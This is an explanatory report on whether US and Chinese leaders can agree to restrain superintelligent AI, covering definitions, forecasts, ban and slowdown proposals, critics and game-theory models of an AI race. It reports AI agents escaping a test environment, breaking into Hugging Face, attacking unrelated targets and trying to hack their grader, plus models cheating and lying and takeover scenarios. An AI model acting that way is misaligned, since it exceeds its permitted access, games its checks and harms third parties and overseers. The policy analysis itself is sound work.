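# Can the great powers' leaders manage the risk from superintelligent AI? The arguments and the historical comparisons

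## What the question is and why it is being asked now

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several well-known AI researchers, and some executives of the companies racing to build it, think it could arrive within years and might kill everyone or leave humans without control of their future. Some people who share that fear want the leaders of the most powerful states, above all the United States and China, to agree to hold the technology back, because a country that stopped alone would leave its rivals free to continue. Others doubt that national leaders will act in time on a danger that has not yet struck. Both sides draw on history, mainly nuclear arms control and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

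### The terms

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, describes it as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute, sets a much higher bar with his example of an AI, or a cluster of AIs, smarter than all eight billion people together. Anyone who drafts a ban has to choose a threshold in the wide range between outperforming any one person and outperforming everyone combined.

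Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a milestone short of superintelligence. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes it as AI that can match or surpass human abilities across a broad range of intellectual tasks, but cautions that people use the term loosely. Many researchers expect the decisive step beyond AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help and each generation speeds up the next.

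An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which people survive but never recover their freedom to shape what happens to them. A war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

AI researchers worry most about reaching such an outcome through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the likelihood of this depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Misuse is a separate danger, in which a state or a group uses an obedient AI to do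 harm, such as making a biological weapon. CBS News quotes a further worry from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, that if the companies do manage to control superintelligence, a handful of people will hold more power than anyone in history.

These dangers give governments different incentives. A system that nobody controls would threaten both the United States and China, so they have a reason to cooperate to prevent it. But if one of them had complete control of the system, it would mainly threaten the other, which therefore has a reason to speed up its own development.

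Great powers are states whose choices can decide an outcome alone. In nuclear arms control they were the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. Statecraft is the diplomacy, threats, inducements and agreements available to their leaders.

### AI in late 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot made mistakes in school arithmetic. Four years later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's model Claude. Nobody had checked the proof when Giella (2026) reported the claim in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, so it may be wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says AI progress began to accelerate sharply around the summer of 2026, which is one of his reasons for wanting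 the industry to slow down.

AI models also help build their successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes this help from full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work.

In 2026, developers were testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into outside organisations' computer systems, ABC News reports.

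The public warnings have come from inside the industry as well as from its critics. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Days later, Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement.

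Executives who describe their product as powerful enough to end the world are also advertising it, and Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse his company of hype and of pushing for rules that suit it. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risk to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), but lawyers routinely put remote dangers into prospectuses. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. Coxon gave up his job, and Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice but a small one compared with the danger its chief executive describes.

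### How soon, if at all

Estimates of when superintelligence might arrive, and what it might do, differ enormously. CBS News collected most of the estimates below in September 2026. Common Dreams reports the figure from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, and the flat denial from the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein.

| Who | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
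|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Arrival of superintelligence | Within 1 to 10 years |
| Darrell West, Brookings Institution | AI that matches human skills across the board | Years, if not decades |
| Melanie Mitchell, Santa Fe Institute | Today's AI against general human abilities | "Nowhere near" |
| Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, University of New Hampshire | Arrival of superintelligence | No risk that it is coming |
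| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 10–20% |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | People lose control within a few decades, if an unfettered race to build superintelligent robots goes ahead | Way above 50% |

These people disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly answering different questions. West does disagree with the AI Futures Project, since West thinks even human-level AI, a lower bar than superintelligence, may take decades. But Mitchell's remark is about the systems of 2026, and someone could accept it and still expect very different systems in 2030. Hinton has also said that Congress has "maybe a year" to act, which is a deadline for politicians, not a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

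The probabilities need even more care. Tegmark's figure is conditional on an unfettered race. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the odds depend on what developers and governments do. He has a commercial interest in that view, since it allows a careful company to keep developing AI, but his logic is sound, because a forecast of disaster in a world without restraint does not apply if leaders impose it.

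All of these are individual judgements about something that has never happened. Serious people disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive within a few years. The argument for acting does not require certainty that it is coming, but a leader who acts will have to do so while respected experts call the danger imaginary.

### Why the United States and China

Most of the companies developing the most advanced AI are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. So is Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Developers need enormous amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, to train and run their models. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. China has strong laboratories, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, a domestic chip industry, and a government able to fund both heavily.

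American politicians fear that restricted chips are still reaching China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped to supply them. Amodei also wants to limit China's remote use of foreign data centres, since a developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Other countries control vital parts of the supply chain, including Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. But only the United States and China combine leading laboratories, huge data centres and the power to resist outside pressure, so a deal that left out either one would leave a major developer free to continue.

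The American government describes the relationship as a contest. Its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The White House uses the term much more broadly than researchers do, so a reader who knows the researchers' definition could mistake this for a national plan to build what Coxon resigned over. In an executive order signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the definition, under which the new term covers whatever American law already calls artificial intelligence. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans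 set, which would include a service that recommends films.

The phrase already had its technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* the week before. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In late November he said the head of the securities regulator would soon make the term mandatory, but IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* found no indication of who would have to use it. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The name does not by itself show that anyone in the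 White House is worried about superintelligence, because the White House uses "super intelligence" and "SI" to mean AI in general. The single word "superintelligence" keeps the researchers' meaning.

### Four questions in one

Whether leaders can manage the risk depends on four smaller questions: do they recognise the danger, will they put it ahead of their rivalry, can they agree on terms, and would the agreement hold, including after they leave office? A lasting deal needs a yes to all four. If each yes were an even chance and independent of the rest, the chance of getting all four would be one in sixteen. In practice the answers are linked, since a badly frightened leader will find it easier to set rivalry aside and accept awkward terms.

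A leader can know the argument for catastrophe and still give it little weight, so what leaders say is a poor measure of how seriously they take the risk. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations to rein in the AI race, but his organisation campaigns for that and has a reason to read it into their speeches. Trump discussed AI and its risks with industry leaders over lunch at the White House, then signed an order that praises its "limitless opportunities".

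Many people who accept the danger disagree about how to deal with rivalry between states. In a race, each side takes less care because it fears that the other will get there first. Amodei rejects a pause partly for this reason. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes him as writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He would have the United States seek China's help on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up and favours a temporary global pause, replies that China also worries about existential risk and that it is far too early to give up on international policy. Both men are making claims about what Chinese leaders would do, which need evidence from China's conduct, including at the summits of 2026.

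Two governments would also have to agree on what to restrict. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed an American law that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist. Amodei would block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but he names no values for the thresholds. Each government would also need a way to check that the other was keeping its word. Inspectors can count chips, but capability is harder to check because it shows only in tests, which a laboratory may not want foreigners to run.

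Public debate tends to skip the question of whether a deal would last. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi Jinping faces no term limit. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators who vote. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. This is limited evidence of political support for a deal with China, because much of the opposition to data centres concerns electricity bills and noise, and members of both parties in Congress were pressing at the same time for tighter controls on chip sales to China.

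Which of these obstacles matters most depends on which forecast is right. If the early end of the AI Futures Project's range is correct, the leaders now in office will have to manage the risk, and the main difficulty is getting them to take it seriously and act quickly. If West is right, an agreement would have to survive several American presidents and at least one change of leader in China before anyone knew whether it had worked.

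## The case for a deal between national leaders

People who want a deal between national leaders usually reason as follows. An AI system that escaped human control would endanger every country, wherever its developers worked. One company or country cannot remove the danger by stopping, because the others would carry on. Only governments can control the chips that all developers need and force every developer to comply. The United States and China could begin without waiting for other countries. Presidents and prime ministers have to take charge because AI advances faster than legislatures and ministries act. Critics dispute each of these steps, and advocates disagree about what leaders should sign.

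### A danger to every country

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of problems called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the models exploited an unknown software flaw, reached the open internet, identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a possible source of the solutions, and broke into its systems. Amodei adds that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack is good evidence that a developer can fail to contain a system during testing, and a national border would not have stopped the agents. But it injured nobody, did little economic damage and fell far short of a takeover.

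Misuse also crosses borders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points out that people can use a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developers work in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can accept this. The argument for banning superintelligence depends on the stronger claim that whoever builds it will probably lose control of it.

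Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make that claim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence with current methods. Developers create a model through an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to say why the model made a particular choice. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues infer that companies are not on track to solve the harder problem of controlling a system far cleverer than its developers. Amodei knows about the same defects but thinks careful developers can make the risk very small. If a government believes Scher and colleagues rather than Amodei, it has no reason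 to want its own companies in front.

Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction should move governments to act. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks. Governments already regulate nuclear power strictly to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. The comparison of stakes is fair, but the comparison of probabilities is weaker because nuclear engineers can estimate risk partly from the failure rates of real equipment, while the AI figures are opinions. A 10% risk justifies an expensive deal only if the deal would remove much of that risk.

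### Stopping alone

The people who build AI say that they cannot slow down by themselves. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint. Some executives describe an easier problem. Lord Hunt recalls in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

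Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates date from late 2025 and are for the time to reach the existing frontier, not to build superintelligence. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, so a pause by the two countries might provide roughly the time he wants. Scher and colleagues think the work could take decades, which would require a worldwide pause.

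The belief that a company cannot stop alone is convenient, because it lets a worried executive carry on. Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. The belief is true of a long halt, which would make a company lose its place at the front, but it does not excuse neglecting the smaller precautions a company can take by itself. Anthropic, for example, has let outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, and it delayed a training run.

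### Governments and their leaders

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why anyone would let the AI industry regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace within days, but Common Dreams reports that other chief executives have been less supportive. A single holdout with enough chips could undo a voluntary slowdown. Competition law also restricts agreements between rivals, so Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver that would let companies agree to limit the rate of progress, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

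Governments also control a physical bottleneck, the supply of advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in favor of tighter export controls, told a Senate committee that access to these chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. But a government that can deny chips to a rival can also limit how its own companies use them, and advocates of a ban rely on that power.

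The American government has already shown that it can move fast. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the government ordered the company to restrict foreign access, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Officials later lifted the controls. They could act within days because they already had legal powers over exports. They do not already have such powers over training. In September the speaker of the House sent members home to campaign, although more than 100 Democrats asked him to keep them in Washington to draft AI safeguards. Common Dreams therefore expected no legislation before January 2027.

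American and Chinese officials achieved little when they met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy officials who, Singer writes, wanted export controls lifted. Their leaders did better two years later, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, had urged a more personal approach in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), arguing that Trump likes direct deals between two leaders and wants a Nobel Peace Prize. The record supports the more modest claim that leaders can open talks that officials could not. But a president cannot judge a testing method, and MacCarthy and Schonander conclude from Geneva that each side should send senior officials and technical experts together.

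There is also disagreement about which countries must take part. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to bring in almost everyone else through influence, offers of security and access to AI, and sanctions if necessary. They do not test this prediction against any case. A critic of Amodei writing for the Toda Peace Institute wants a United Nations process in which the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help to set the standards. Two governments could plausibly begin a halt, but maintaining it for decades would mean asking other countries to accept inspections and give up chips under rules they had little part in writing.

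### What the advocates want

The proposals range from a worldwide halt to a regular meeting of experts.

| Proposal | Terms | Enforcement | First step for leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | No large training runs; limits on AI research | Inspections, sanctions, then disruption of forbidden projects | Transparency and confidence-building measures |
| Miotti | National bans on superintelligence, joined by bilateral agreements | Deterrence and control of chips; no global regulator | Pass a ban at home and seek agreements abroad |
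| Amodei | Slower gains in capability; chip export controls stay | Independent evaluators inside companies, later backed by law | Require evaluators at every leading company; seek China's cooperation on safety |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary | Still to be designed | American support for an international effort to develop the tools |
| Singer | Talks on testing models for extreme risks | None | Begin the conversation |
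| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular exchange of technical practice | None; each side acts for its own reasons | Send officials with authority and experts with knowledge |

### Prohibition

The case for a ban is simplest if Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are right. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. On that view, nobody can win the race to build it, and it wouldn't help if a more careful developer got there first.

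Scher and colleagues turned the idea into a draft agreement, run by a council whose first members would be the United States and China. Developers could not train a model using more than 10²⁴ calculations (floating-point operations), and would need approval and monitoring for a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train a new model on that scale, although people could keep using existing ones. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have physical access to them.

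Limits on computing power become less effective over time as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, putting it below the level that inspectors monitor. The draft therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to check through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a new algorithm can be kept on a laptop or in someone's head, whereas inspectors can find a data centre by its power consumption. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they see no way to make the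 halt last without it.

They also warned that delay would make the agreement harder to enforce. They wanted governments to stop before anyone trained a system that could automate much of AI research, because after that inspectors would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a deal now would need more intrusive checks than those in the draft.

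Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants a narrower ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he proposes outlawing only superintelligence and leaving companies free to develop other AI for defence and business. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments not to wait for another warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger to be real. Miotti describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that can outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Inspectors could not check for that behaviour until the systems existed, which would be too late. They can measure the MIRI threshold, but it would also cover many models that threaten nobody.

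Hausenloy proposes a similar split, in which the United States would compete hard in ordinary AI but make sure that nobody builds superintelligence, if necessary by threatening cyberattacks on data centres that broke the rules. A president could persuade voters to accept this more easily than a general halt. Separating the two kinds of AI would be difficult, because developers of both use the same chips and many of the same methods.

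Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have started on the domestic part of a deal by proposing bills to ban superintelligence, Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons would ban it in Britain and require the government to champion an international ban. Miotti counts more than 70 British parliamentarians who have called on the prime minister to adopt it. Common Dreams reports that the American bill, from Sanders and Casar, would let the authorities close down a company that broke the ban and imprison individual developers for up to 20 years. No national law binds a laboratory in another country, so these bills matter for the deal chiefly if they persuade other governments to follow.

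Opponents worry that a ban would give governments dangerous powers to track chips and watch researchers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but reply that without a ban, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. This answers opponents who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it is coming would see no benefit in accepting the surveillance.

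### A slower pace

Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had more time.

Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* has three steps. First, companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The steps need not happen strictly in order, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's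 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should cooperate while they wait for laws. In November he added an outline for American legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei models one of them, a speed limit on self-improvement, on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but Washington and Beijing would have to admit each other's evaluators or find some that both trusted. Amodei's evaluators so far work only in companies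 that invited them.

People who want a ban think all this is too weak. Miotti argues that a slower route to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction. That goes too far, because a delay helps if researchers use it to solve the problem. How much it helps depends on how hard the problem is, which nobody knows. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attacks the strategy behind the plan. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead the industry so that rivals copy its safety practices, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that a leading company also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

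China may not see the plan as an invitation, since it combines cooperation on safety with tighter limits on chips. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's development.

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for less than Amodei does. It urges the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, but does not call for anyone to slow down yet. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording. The Decoder found considerable doubt among the signers. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines,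 would rather the companies began designing the tools themselves. The letter is strong evidence that senior people in the industry want a way to slow AI research, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on when to use it.

### Technical talks

Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote shortly before the Beijing summit that the two governments should discuss how to test models for the most extreme risks. He opposes any trade of chips for safety promises and thinks a grand bargain on AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. Under his proposal, each side would keep some information secret, such as its methods for getting a model to reveal sensitive data. He is more hopeful than he would have been in 2024 because Chinese researchers now test for extreme risks too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that results from the Shanghai AI Lab resembled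 his company's.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution two months later, want talks without bargaining. Experts would meet regularly to compare how they test and secure models against a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with weapons, and faulty code that could damage vital infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls, limits on China's open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) and Chinese access to American models. The precedent is a 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi both said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither made his restraint conditional on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo wants a crisis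 mechanism with agreed red lines.

An exchange of this kind suits precautions that each country would want whatever the other did, such as keeping its models away from terrorists. It does not work for precautions that would make a country lose its place in the race, because a government will not take those without a promise in return. Still, the two camps are closer than they first appear. Scher and colleagues would begin their staged plan with transparency and confidence-building, and MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines might follow once the two countries trust each other more. The camps disagree about where the process should end and how much time there is. Building trust gradually may be too slow if, as Amodei fears, a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year.

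### Critics of the premises

Some critics think superintelligence is the wrong target for policy. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned that the idea assumed AI would keep improving as developers added data and computing power. He also doubted that investors would keep paying for it. These technical doubts look weaker now, because by 2026 developers were using AI to help build its successors. His policy objections remain stronger. Leaders have limited attention, and focusing on a hypothetical system leaves them less time for privacy, discrimination or jobs. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then in existence, so companies faced little pressure over the products they were already selling. Licences for advanced training would also favour large companies over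 small ones. Scher and colleagues answer that a halt would also help with unemployment and misuse, but their draft leaves current models in use, so it would do little about the harm those models cause.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies to an essay in which Miotti called for a treaty. It dismisses the takeover scenario as science fiction and argues that a ban would deprive people of AI's help against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. An AI that can design a virus, for instance, might also design the vaccine. Losing that help would be a serious loss, and the MIRI draft's exemptions for existing models and specialised tools would preserve only part of it. But AI could help with some dangers and still create a new one. The vaccine would also have to arrive in time, and Scher and colleagues expect attackers to get ahead of defenders at least for a while.

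Others accept that the technology will be immensely powerful and want the United States to win. Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that AI built in authoritarian countries would inevitably carry authoritarian values, and that America had to prevail. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies must lead to shape the rules, and should protect their large advantage in computing power. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Clark did not think winning was enough, and a year after his testimony he signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

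In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but questions what winning would mean. He asks which capabilities a country must lead in, for how long, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and allies also matter. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Supporters of the race can answer that a lead gives a careful developer time to stop and check its work before a rival catches up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this lead was about six months in late 2025.

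## What models of races and arms control predict

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists and security researchers use it to work out when two countries that both fear an AI disaster would hold back, and when they would race anyway. The answers depend on how likely and how harmful each government thinks the disaster would be, and on how much it trusts its rival to hold back too.

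### A worked example

Suppose that two great powers each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or race. If both restrain them, each gets a payoff of 8. If only one races, it wins and gets 10, while the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5, since either might win. But whenever anyone races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both countries with −20 instead. The numbers are illustrative, and different ones would change every threshold below.

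A country's expected payoff is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A country that races alone gets 10 with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, so its expected payoff is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| This country | Its rival | Expected payoff | If p = 2% | If p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 8 | 8 | 8 |
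| Races | Restrains | 10 − 30p | 9.4 | 4 |
| Restrains | Races | −20p | −0.4 | −4 |
| Races | Races | 5 − 25p | 4.5 | 0 |

When p is 2%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gives it 9.4 rather than 8 if the rival holds back, and 4.5 rather than −0.4 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 4.5 each, although they would get 8 each if both held back. Promising to hold back would do little to prevent this, because each country would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

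Restraint becomes the best reply to restraint when 8 is more than 10 − 30p, that is, when p exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%. The countries are then in an assurance game, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will hold back only if it expects the other to do so. Racing is still the best reply to racing, since 5 − 25p is more than −20p for any p below 1. A country that holds back alone gives up the prize and remains exposed to a disaster caused by its rival.

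How much a leader must trust the rival before holding back depends on p. Let q be the probability that the rival will hold back. When p is 20%, restraint gives 8q − 4(1 − q) and racing gives 4q. These are equal when q is 0.5, so a leader should hold back only if at least 50% sure that the rival will. The threshold is 82% when p is 10%, and 16% when p is 50%.

Nobody knows p, so which game the leaders play depends on what they believe it is. If an American president puts p at 20% and a Chinese leader puts it at 2%, the Chinese leader will race whatever the president does. A president who knows this will race as well, despite expecting a one-in-five chance of disaster. Even two frightened leaders may race if neither knows that the other is frightened. A worse disaster would lower the probability at which restraint becomes the best reply to restraint. If the disaster left each country with a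 payoff of −200 instead of −20, that probability would be only about 1%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, the model on which most later work builds. In this model, each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results as showing that competition leads teams to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. For example, a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to get in front. But the model assumes that a disaster is never worse than total defeat, which is strange if the disaster is human extinction.

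*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a prisoner's dilemma more directly. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses to work on safety then loses security whenever its rival carries on, so both reduce safety work to the minimum. This conclusion is built into the definition, which leaves out disaster, so a pause could never be worthwhile however likely disaster was. The paper's justification is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while loss of control lies in the future. That distinction weakens as superintelligence gets closer.

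*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of people who want to race to build superintelligence, but argues that they are reasons not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. A rival that understood the stakes might attack before the project was finished. And the few people in charge of a controlled superintelligence could overthrow their own government. Rational governments should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and would build it themselves only if they expected others to.

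Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will cooperate with probability q can expect 10q from cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) from racing, so cooperating is better if q is above about 11%. This is why they think inspectors would not have to catch every violation. The low threshold depends on their judgement that winning alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint, and a government confident of controlling its own superintelligence would not share that judgement.

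Another of their examples shows how a government that values survival above everything could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it will build. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would change that decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that builds because it fears a rival's project makes that project more likely.

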